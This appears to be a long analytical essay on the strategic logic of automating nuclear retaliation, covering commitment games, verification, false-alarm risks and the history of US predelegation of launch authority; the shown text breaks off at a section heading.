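A rival may know that a state has automated its crisis decisions without knowing what the software does. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, study this case with a bargaining game. One player offers the other a low or a high share. If the second player accepts a low offer, the first gets $5 and the second gets $1. Accepting a high offer reverses the amounts, and rejecting either offer leaves both with nothing. The second player would like to threaten to reject a low offer, but the threat isn't credible because $1 is better than nothing, so the first player makes a low offer.

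The second player can hire an agent to answer for him. A "tough" contract pays the agent for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, while a "weak" contract pays her for accepting any offer. The first player sees the agent but not the contract. If he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five, he makes a low offer, and the second player has wasted money on the agent. If he thinks the chance is lower, he makes a high offer. Either belief can support an equilibrium.

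Koçkesen and Ok consider the second belief more reasonable. Nobody would pay an agent to accept the same low offer he would have accepted himself, so hiring one suggests that the contract is tough. They prove this more generally for games in which players take turns and only one can delegate. If the principal could do better in some Nash equilibrium in which the other side still responds sensibly, he will delegate and benefit from it, provided delegation is cheap enough and the other side draws reasonable conclusions from seeing him delegate.

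This is consistent with Katz, because the high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome. But it rested on a threat that the second player would not have carried out, and the hidden contract makes that threat believable. A sealed machine might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

The inference is weaker for military machines, because a government may buy one for other reasons, such as faster missile defense or a way to retaliate if its leaders die. A rival who sees a new launch computer therefore can't conclude that it is there to make threats. But with the Chicken payoffs, the rival should still yield if it thinks there is more than about an 18 percent chance that the computer always stands firm.

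### When the rival's information is slightly wrong

Even rare mistakes by intelligence agencies can undermine a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the first move with even slight error.

An original example shows why. A state chooses whether to build a machine that always retaliates, and the rival then decides whether to challenge. The machine has a 2 percent chance of starting an accidental war, which lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.2. The other payoffs are those used earlier for deterrence, with the state's listed first.

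| | Rival holds back | Rival challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds the machine** | −0.2, −0.2 | −10, −10 |
| **State builds nothing** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If the rival always knows whether the machine exists, the state builds it and the rival holds back, so the state gets −0.2 instead of −1. Now suppose the rival's spies are wrong one time in a hundred. If the rival were certain that the state had built the machine, it would dismiss a report of no machine as a rare mistake and hold back anyway. The state could then do 0.2 better by building nothing, so the rival can't be certain in equilibrium that the machine exists. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes has the state building nothing and the rival challenging regardless of what its spies report.

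Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium that stays close to the original outcome when the error is small. In the illustration, the state builds the machine about 91 percent of the time. The rival holds back whenever its spies report a machine, and challenges about 22 percent of the time when they report none. These challenges give the state a reason to build the machine rather than rely on the rival to assume it has. The state's expected payoff is −0.22, so it loses very little to the error.

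The equilibrium holds only if the spies are fairly accurate. If they overlook a real machine, the rival may issue a challenge and start a war. With these payoffs, building the machine is never worthwhile once the spies are wrong more than about 7 percent of the time, even if the rival believes every report.

The same kind of error has a different effect in Chicken. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) explains Bagwell's result that the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the game in which both sides move at once. In one of these, the state stands firm and the rival yields, which is the outcome the state wants. In the other, the state yields and the rival stands firm. A rival convinced that the state will yield can treat any report of an automated rule as a mistake and stand firm, and a state that expects this should not install the rule. The state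 could choose between the two equilibria by moving first if observation were perfect, but with noise it has to rely on the rival taking the report seriously.

Huck and Müller tested the theory on economics students in Berlin. In each pair, a leader chose whether to commit to an aggressive move, and a follower received a report of the choice and responded. A leader who committed earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave way and 1.60 if not. The ordinary outcome without commitment paid 3.20. Depending on the group, the reports were always right, wrong 1 percent of the time, or wrong 10 percent.

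With 1 percent error, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 percent error, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with 11 leaders, 9 committed in each of the last three rounds. Followers ignored only 16 of the 212 reports that the leader had committed. Experienced players' behavior was therefore much closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction than to Bagwell's.

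For nuclear crises, however, the first round may be the better guide, because governments will not get five practice rounds with an automated launch system. At 10 percent error, most leaders began by not committing and changed their minds only after seeing how followers reacted. Practice doesn't always lead to commitment in theory either. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechssler compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example, and the outcome without a first-mover advantage could prevail in all but one.

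*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A rival that is sure what it will find won't pay to look, so the state has no reason to build an automated agent to influence it. This result also weakens if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that in a contest where the follower can pay for a more precise signal, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

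These disagreements are about which equilibrium people will reach, and mathematics alone won't settle that. Under most of the models, though, a government should make its system easy and cheap for the rival to detect.

### Announcing a machine without building it

The easiest way to inform a rival is to make an announcement, but a state can announce a machine it hasn't built. In the illustration, a state that announces its machine and builds it loses 0.2 from the accident risk, while a state that only makes the announcement loses nothing if the rival believes it. If the rival challenges anyway, the bluffer loses 1 and the honest state loses 10. Bluffing is therefore better whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this and has no other evidence should ignore the announcement.

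Some bluffs may still succeed, because other governments might want the machine for different reasons. Suppose that one in five governments announcing such a system has built it, perhaps to secure its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, and that the rival can't tell which ones have. A challenge then has an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 percent chance of leading to war, so the rival should hold back. The four in five that are bluffing get the benefit of the machine without its risk. But if this attracts more bluffers and the share of real machines falls below about one in eleven, the announcement no longer deters a challenge, even for governments that built the machine.

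A state with a real machine can also lie about its settings. Schelling's lottery deters a challenger at odds of 10 percent. A government might announce those odds but set the machine to 1 percent, which would reduce the risk of war if a challenge came anyway. Nobody could discover this from a few peaceful years, or even from a single challenge that did not set off the machine, since nine out of ten challenges would not set off a real 10 percent lottery either.

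A rival may fear an automated system that nobody has announced or built, even though a real system kept secret, such as Perimeter, can't frighten it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, in which they consistently connected the abilities of its private developer, DeepMind, with the power of the American state. A government could therefore acquire a reputation for automated warfare through the success of its software companies, and that reputation could be difficult to lose.

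### Four things to verify

To believe an automated threat, a rival has to be satisfied that:

- the system exists and could carry out the response;
- it is switched on;
- its rule is the one the state has described;
- no hidden override or later change will stop it.

Satellites and observed tests can help confirm that the system exists. They reveal much less about whether it is on, because a government can turn it on for a test in the morning and off by the afternoon. Checking the rule requires access to the software. The last item is the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to show that something does not exist anywhere in the system, including in places they don't know about.

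Hidden overrides are a serious problem because a government that faces a challenge would rather lose 1 than 10. It would therefore like to tell its rival that nobody can stop the response, while telling one trusted engineer how to stop it. Economists' models often exclude this by assumption. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and agent can't renegotiate after the game begins, and they limit their conclusion to settings where renegotiation is costly or restricted. A government doesn't need to negotiate with a machine, because it can load new software.

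How much confidence a rival needs depends on the machine. Suppose the rule is certain to fire if all four conditions hold, the state backs down if any of them fails, and the rival's doubts about each are independent. In Chicken, the rival should then yield if it is at least 66 percent sure of each condition. If the rule fires only 20 percent of the time, the rival must be about 98 percent sure of each. A low-odds rule does less damage when the rival fails to yield, but it needs much better verification. (Doubts with a common cause, such as a government's record of lying, overlap, so the rival would need somewhat less confidence in each condition.)

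Code is harder to inspect than troops. A brigade stationed in a border town is visible from the air, takes time to move, and would be in danger if war began, so a rival can learn something from its presence even if its government says nothing. Software has no comparable size or location. The same computers can run a program that retaliates or one that does nothing, and the program may be replaced the day after inspectors read it. Even full access to a learned policy might not let a rival predict what it will do, since such policies can surprise their owners.

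Inspection can also weaken the system. A rival that reads the code can learn how the machine recognizes an attack, and therefore how to avoid triggering it and perhaps how to disable it. In the earlier model, the rival prefers yielding to attacking the machine if the chance of disabling it is below about 82 percent. If the published code raised that chance from 60 to 85 percent, the rival would attack. A state therefore wants to prove what its machine will do without revealing how it works.

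A state could use cryptography to fix its trigger in secret and later prove that it had never moved it. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar method for a secret yes-or-no choice. The player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can easily tell which, but the player can later reveal the factors to prove what the choice was. The rival, however, has to decide before the state reveals its proof, and the published number doesn't prove that the machine follows the secret choice.

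### Verifying restraint

A state may also want to prove that its machines will *not* do something. To reassure a rival, it wants to prove that humans can override the system and will do so, whereas when making a threat it wants the rival to believe that there is no override. A state therefore has a reason to overstate human control of its software when it offers reassurance and to understate human control of the same software when it makes a threat.

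Patell and Guest examine the second problem on a large scale. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to reduce the risk that a frightened rival starts a preventive war. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also discuss public promises, which work because breaking them would harm whoever made them.

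They identify two difficulties that also apply to automated weapons. First, a state's behavior now may not show how it would behave with much more power. A penalty large enough to make it keep a promise today may not deter it once breaking the promise would bring a decisive advantage, so an aggressive government could act with restraint until its system was ready. Second, a state's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people change their minds, so an inspector who finds a working human veto has learned only about the current government and the current software.

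Patell and Guest answer the first difficulty by making the forbidden action difficult or impossible instead of merely expensive. For automated weapons, a launcher with no electronic connection to the warning system would be more reassuring than a promise never to use such a connection. They also think reassurance is easier than it seems, because rivals don't need complete confidence. If a rival already doubts that the dangerous capability is possible, or that the United States wants to use it, a modest increase in confidence may be enough to prevent a war.

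### Programs that can read each other

If both sides could see everything, they could use rules that depend on the other side's rule. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what happens when each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read.

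For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The same idea can be applied to the earlier version of the crisis in which war costs each side only 0.5 and both stand firm. Cooperating here means yielding, so a "matching" program yields only to its exact copy. The table lists the state's payoff first.

| | Rival submits the matching program | Rival always stands firm |
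|---|---|---|
| **State submits the matching program** | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **State always stands firm** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **State always yields** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

If the rival submits the matching program, the state does best to submit it too. Standing firm no longer earns 1 at the rival's expense, because the rival's program detects the difference and stands firm as well. Both sides therefore yield and get 0, even in a single crisis with no later ones in which to punish each other. Peace is still not guaranteed, because the old result in which both sides always stand firm remains an equilibrium. If the rival always stands firm, the state gets −0.5 whether it submits the matching program or always stands firm itself.

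Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs like these can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In Chicken, each side can limit the other to −1 by standing firm, so the programs can sustain mutual restraint, which gives each side 0, but also an arrangement in which the state wins every dispute and the rival always backs down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists transparency between AI agents as a research direction for problems of commitment and trust, and threats and extortion among the risks in the same area.

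Two conditional rules can also be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Two militaries that each had a rule to respond one level more violently than the other would have the same problem, and they would escalate until they ran out of levels. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the device the other side has chosen instead of to its final action, and by requiring every pair of devices to produce a definite result.

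They then prove a folk theorem for two-player games that covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's. Either player can decline to commit and instead play the original game. The additional outcomes come from a lottery that neither side can rig. Each side submits a random number between 0 and 1, the devices add the two and keep only the fractional part, and the result determines what both sides do. In one of their examples, two firms consider entering a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, and if both enter, each earns 1. If the firms share equally, Tennenholtz's programs can give each at most about 2.78, while a fair lottery over who enters gives each an average of 5. Two states could use the same kind of lottery to settle who owns an island that neither is willing to divide.

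Both theorems assume that the programs run as written and that the players can't replace them after the comparison. In Tennenholtz's model, one computer reads and runs each player's program. Rival militaries have no such computer, and would have to show each other the code they most want to hide. Kalai and colleagues leave open what players can achieve with only partly observable devices.

An exact comparison also counts trivial differences as mismatches, so an extra space in one government's copy would make the matching programs treat each other as hostile. Each side would then lose 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, but in Chicken the mismatch would start a war in which each loses 10. A 1 percent chance of such a mismatch would reduce each side's expected payoff in Chicken from 0 to −0.1, the same as in ordinary Chicken without machines.

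## Models of error and accidental war

An automated response can deter deliberate attacks and still make war more likely, because the machine may fire when nobody has attacked. In a hypothetical example, a state faces a 1 percent chance of deliberate attack each year, and automating its response would cut this to 0.2 percent. Automation would then reduce the total risk of war only if it added less than 0.8 percentage points to the annual chance of a mistaken launch.

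A machine with an error rate of 0.1 percent a year easily meets this test, since it cuts the total annual risk from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. Over 30 years, that error rate still adds up to about a 3 percent chance of accidental war, but the total risk is about 9 percent with the machine and 26 percent without it.

Automation can't remove more risk of deliberate attack than the state already faced, but the risk of accidental war it adds has no such limit. If the chance of deliberate attack was 0.1 percent a year, a machine with the same annual error rate would break even only if it deterred every attack. Governments don't know either number. RAND reports that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models this risk using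 the chance of a crisis, the rate of false alarms, and the probability that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. Full automation removes the leaders' decision, so every alarm that crosses the trigger threshold leads to a launch.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives the example of a radar that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Spending more money can reduce both errors. For a given budget, though, a state that demands less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms.

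Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, works out the tradeoff between missed attacks and mistaken retaliation for an alliance of four states that vote on whether to retaliate. In the most favorable case, each member votes to retaliate after 85 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of the time when there has been no attack. The same arithmetic applies to four sensors wired to a launch computer, where the threshold is the number of sensors that must report an attack before the computer launches.

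The yearly figures in the table rest on two further assumptions, both invented: that one innocent incident per decade is alarming enough to test the system, and that the yearly chance of deliberate attack falls steadily from 1 percent to 0.2 percent as the response becomes certain.

| Sensors that must agree | Responds to a real attack | Responds to an innocent incident | Deliberate attack per year | Mistaken launch per year | Total per year |
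|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.95% | 18.5% | 0.20% | 1.85% | 2.05% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 0.21% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.005% | 0.29% |
| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 0.58% | Below 0.0001% | 0.58% |

The most sensitive setting is twice as dangerous as having no machine. Lowering the number of sensors that must agree from four to three makes a response to a real attack much more likely and adds very few accidents. Lowering it from two to one adds many accidents and makes a response only slightly more likely. The total risk is lowest when three sensors must agree, even though the machine then fails to respond to about one attack in nine.

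Averaged over 13 sets of assumptions about the members, a threshold of two votes produces retaliation after 92 percent of attacks and 12 percent of the time when there was no attack. Aambø prefers this threshold because it gives the largest gap between the two response rates, but that measure ignores how often attacks and innocent incidents occur. Aambø concludes that deterrence would be quite credible in most situations. That is true, but a 12 percent chance of retaliating against a country that did nothing is a large risk for a nuclear alliance to accept.

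A more sensitive trigger may also be unnecessary. Aambø's condition for deterrence is the same as in Schelling's lottery, so any chance of retaliation above 1/11 would deter the challenger in the earlier examples. Even the strictest setting in the table responds more than half the time, so it would deter this challenger with almost no risk of a mistake. More sensitivity is useful only against rivals with more to gain or less to lose.

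Governments also set a threshold when they choose how long to wait before launching. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American launch policies, ranging from launch on warning to launch only after impact. They proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under each policy. Marsh, in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found that accidental war was not very probable under a policy of launching under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

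### What an alarm is worth

An accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10 million, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. The record of real systems is far worse, and includes the two most prominent Soviet and Russian cases in Podvig (2025), from 1983 and 1995. Over 10 million days, the hypothetical system would detect an average of 0.99 attacks and raise about 10 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

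In Schelling's analysis, whether to launch on such an alarm depends on the odds of an attack and on how bad each mistake would be. At a 9 percent chance of attack, the odds are about ten to one that the alarm is false, so launching makes sense only if failing to respond to a real attack would be more than ten times as bad as starting a war by mistake. If the state's weapons would survive the attack, waiting would do little harm and launching is very hard to justify.

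An alarm is more likely to be genuine in a crisis. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 10,000 a day, an alarm is genuine 99 percent of the time. But this relies on somebody's estimate of the tension, and a mistaken estimate can make a false alarm convincing. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radar, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. A tense month and one faulty sensor might therefore have been enough to produce high confidence in an attack that wasn't happening.

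Successful deterrence also makes any given alarm more likely to be false. If automation cuts the chance of attack to a fifth of its previous level, as in the opening example, the share of genuine alarms falls from 9 percent to about 2 percent. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found a related effect in a model of cyberattacks, where the defender can't be sure who attacked or whether anyone did. A defender who can commit in advance should retaliate more often after some signals than it would without the commitment, but less often after others, because the commitment has discouraged attackers and made those signals more likely to be false. They therefore reject the common advice to promise more retaliation after every signal.

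### Schelling on accidents and decisions

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) objected to the phrase "accidental war", arguing that accidents only trigger the decisions that cause wars. Besides preventing accidents, a government therefore has to arrange its forces so that nobody who sees something alarming on a screen feels compelled to attack.

Schelling thought the pressure to attack in a crisis came from the advantage of striking first. A state that loses nothing by waiting an hour can find out whether an alarm was real, but a state that could lose its whole force in that hour is under great pressure to act, and its rival, knowing this, is under pressure to act sooner. Schelling therefore distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air, for example, might cause more crashes, but it also protects some of the force from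 a surprise attack, so the government has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

This is a strong argument for spending money on weapons that can survive an attack rather than on faster responses. Either can ensure retaliation, but a state that relies on speed faces what Schelling called "an awful choice" whenever a warning arrives. He pointed out that the best electronics are no help if the person in charge is "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as quickly as a computer. A state can avoid that delay by letting the computer act, but the computer will then act just as quickly on a false alarm.

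Automation also changes which decisions cause wars. If a machine launches on its own, people made the relevant decision when they chose the launch threshold, perhaps years earlier and without knowing what the sensors would report. Schelling's remedy of constraining decisions then has to apply to the machine's design.

### When restraint offers less protection

Schelling thought accidental war was a problem of deterrence. A rival has to believe that attacking would be worse than peace, and also worse than waiting and perhaps being attacked. A machine that gives false alarms makes waiting more dangerous.

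As with Schelling's faulty launch systems, a risk of retaliation deters an attack only to the extent that the attack increases that risk. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, if a country is hit 90 percent of the time when it attacks and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, the threat deters it only if its gain from attacking is less than 80 percent of its loss from being hit. Aambø's condition omits this effect because it sets the rival's payoff from restraint at zero, however often the alliance retaliates by mistake.

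Small errors make little difference to an ordinary challenger, but they matter more to a rival that is considering a first strike out of fear. Suppose the rival would lose 10 in a war the other side starts and 3 in a war it starts itself. It should strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 30 percent. If the other side's forces could survive and retaliate, so that the rival would lose 8 by striking first, the threshold rises to 80 percent. An automated system that retaliates after an attack can raise this threshold, but one that must launch before its missiles are destroyed mostly raises the rival's fear of being attacked.

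Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this can happen to people who calculate correctly. In the version he later included in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some fixed chance of attacking irrationally. If *h* is 0.5, a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of an irrational attack is below 50 percent. Fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the original danger, because either that danger is large enough to make one side attack at once, or both sides can see that it isn't.

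The result changes when both sides have imperfect warning systems that they can adjust. A state that feels threatened makes its trigger more sensitive, which raises its chance of attacking by mistake, and the rival responds by adjusting its own trigger. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 percent plus half of the other's. They settle at 2 percent each. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent. If each adds all of it, they never settle, and the danger keeps growing. (These numbers are invented, but Schelling's model has the same kind of multiplier.)

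Schelling found that the resulting settings reflect a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be safer with less sensitive triggers. In the symmetric case, if peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, both would even prefer to give up their warning systems if such an agreement could be enforced. A fixed automated threshold could help because it stays the same when the rival becomes nervous, but only until one of the governments changes the setting in a crisis.

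### Designs that are only partly automatic

A state may do best to automate its response enough to deter its rival while keeping some protection against mistakes. Each protection weakens the commitment somewhat, but as with Schelling's lottery, a response can deter without being certain.

Suppose the machine in the base-rate example needs reports from two sensors, each as accurate as the original one. It then detects 98 percent of attacks instead of 99. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, almost every alarm is genuine. But if 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from something that fools both, only about 91 percent of the machine's alarms are genuine, and if 10 percent do, only about half are. Aambø assumes that members' errors are independent but admits that this is highly unlikely in practice. Two satellites that use the same software may be little better than one. Requiring both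 reports also helps an attacker, who can stop the response by blinding either sensor.

**Delay.** A machine could wait for confirmed explosions before it responds, but an attack might destroy the machine or its weapons first. With the earlier deterrence payoffs, the threat of retaliation still deters an attack if the chance that enough survives to respond is above 1 in 11. Submarines and hardened missile sites can therefore make a long delay possible. A state whose forces would probably not survive has much less time to wait. Sennott (1986) described growing fears that fast missiles and automated warning would leave too little time in a crisis to identify a false alarm.

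The machine might answer a doubtful warning with less than full retaliation, so that a mistake does less damage. But a smaller response must be more certain to deter an attack. If the challenger would lose 2 instead of 10, the chance of a response must exceed one in three to deter a gain of 1. Baliga and colleagues also found that adding a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because a defender who is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one. A preset rule could reserve the weaker response for doubtful cases, but a clever rival would then try to make its attack look doubtful.

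Schelling thought a controlled response could be the better deterrent against a frightened rival, since it makes waiting safer for them. But he acknowledged that a rival who expects to be able to surrender partway through a war will be less afraid of starting one.

**An override.** An operator who stops nine out of ten mistaken launches and one out of five genuine ones would be worth having, because the chance of responding to a real attack falls only from 99 to about 79 percent, which is still enough to deter in the earlier examples. But an operator who knows that 91 percent of alarms are false, and can't tell which, may stop every launch, and the rival would then have no retaliation to fear. Another may trust the machine and stop none. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023), an informal research note, raises the possibility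 of such overtrust even for systems that only advise. The override is useful only if the operator has evidence the machine lacks and enough time to consider it.

A state could also avoid the risk of error in most years by switching the system on only during a crisis, when an alarm is more likely to be real. But it would later have to switch the system off, and Schelling pointed out that the end of an emergency is itself dangerous. While both sides are on high alert, whichever relaxes first may be exposed to attack, yet staying on alert makes false alarms more likely. He recommended planning beforehand for both sides to relax together.

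### Whether better AI removes the trade-off

Better software could greatly ease this trade-off. If it reduced the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example to 1 in 10 million a day without missing more attacks, half of all alarms would be genuine instead of 9 percent. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model. The harder problem is verifying that the software is this accurate before trusting it with a launch.

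Ordinary testing can't establish that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in a million. To be 95 percent confident of that, a government would need about 3 million days without one, or more than 8,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would not help much, because they would all be observing the same events. Simulations are faster, but they test only events that somebody thought to simulate.

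The training data has a similar gap, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack. A learned system would have to recognize one from simulations, tests and accidents. Rethink Priorities calls the resulting weakness brittleness, meaning that a system fails in situations not covered by its training. Older systems built from handwritten rules have a similar problem. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems, including airline autopilots, can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. An automated launch system would operate mostly in routine conditions, and a crisis would probably be unlike them.

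An adversary can also deceive the software by looking for cases that it gets wrong. Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019 how false inputs could cause neural networks to make confident mistakes, a problem with no known solution at the time, and how someone could corrupt the training data. A low average error rate gives little protection against an opponent who chooses the input. Rethink Priorities considers a third country or terrorist group that fakes an attack warning to start a war between two others. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker who wants to avoid blame prefers to imitate a country that is already aggressive and easy to identify. A machine that had learned to suspect that country would be especially easy to mislead.

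Even accurate new evidence can weaken deterrence if the defender has not committed in advance to a rule for retaliating. In an example from *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then learn to detect a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, though they find it in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the United States suspects a false alarm and retaliates less, so North Korea increases its attacks to a third of the time. A government that had delegated retaliation to a machine could avoid this by programming it to ignore the missing code, but the machine would then retaliate on evidence that the government had good reason to doubt.

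Governments may also use an improvement for something other than reducing accidents. Schelling cautioned that better warning technology is not always stabilizing, since it can lead both sides to choose settings with more false alarms. A state that buys a sensor with half the errors might use it to detect more attacks, or to justify removing the person who checked the old one.

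## The historical record of delegated and automated launch authority

No government has publicly handed nuclear retaliation to a machine and used it to threaten a rival, so the models have no direct historical test. But American presidents secretly authorized officers to use nuclear weapons without further approval, and the Soviet Union built a system that automated much of its retaliation.

Both were responses to what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to fire when the proper authority gives the order, and never to fire otherwise. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. Requiring a code from the president stops a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer from retaliating after the president is dead. Giving officers the code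 lets them retaliate in that case, but it also lets them start a war.

### American predelegation

Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons in specified circumstances. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), President Eisenhower first approved it in 1956, for air defense forces facing a bomber attack on the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. He wanted them to respond quickly if a Soviet attack on Washington killed the country's leaders.

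The conditions depended on the kind of attack. Documents that the National Security Archive later obtained, including a 1964 summary by the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, describe them as follows:

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines are about to fire missiles at it | None | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
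| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | Soviet territory, if the president can't be reached |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Every effort, unless catastrophic defeat is imminent | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |

The instructions in the last row allowed more than retaliation for a nuclear attack. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, notes that they mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces from conventional ones. If the Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany without using a nuclear weapon, the American commander in Europe could have used one first.

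Eisenhower tried to keep the authority narrow, and it ended as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. The instructions in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn the crews of retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which was possible with bombers but not with missiles.

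Eisenhower also didn't want commanders to delegate the authority further without his approval. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command, this happened there anyway. The command's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had given similar authority to subordinates who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An automated system might malfunction, but it would not have passed its authority to other systems because of unreliable communications.

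President Kennedy kept the instructions, although Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war. They were therefore in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake a single accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide to launch. But a year later he recommended updated instructions that were basically the same. Blair's research indicates that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s, and a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, cited sources who said some elements still existed.

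Successive governments hid all this from the public as well as the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would find out and restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. When Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson didn't correct the record.

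Keeping the authority secret and denying it in public makes more sense if Eisenhower mainly wanted to be sure that somebody could retaliate than if he wanted to make a commitment. Soviet planners might have guessed that American commanders had such authority, but Eisenhower did not rely on that.

### Locks, and the debate over Pakistan

Permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon, moved American policy toward "never". In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Other weapons received them later, but American missile submarines had none throughout the Cold War. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reports that the Strategic Air Command disliked the restriction so much that it set its codes to strings of zeros, which the Defense Department discovered only in 1977. The Air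 Force has denied that its missiles ever used such a code.

The protection locks provide also depends on who holds the codes. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian military commands both had all the codes needed for an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that only the presidents had them. This arrangement protects against an unauthorized launch by a crew but not by a headquarters.

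Pakistan's version of the dilemma is harder because its main rival is next door. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers, intended to stop an Indian armored advance. Its short range means it has to be near the front, where Indian forces might destroy it or cut its communications before permission to fire arrived. Critics therefore argue that Pakistan would have to delegate launch authority to field commanders once a war began. Pakistani officials reply that control is centralized under the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs.

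Outsiders can't determine whether Pakistan's local commanders could fire missiles on their own, and Pakistan may benefit from that uncertainty. An Indian general who suspects they could has a reason to stop, even if Pakistan's denials are true. But the same suspicion could lead India to attack the missiles early.

### A delegate who can refuse

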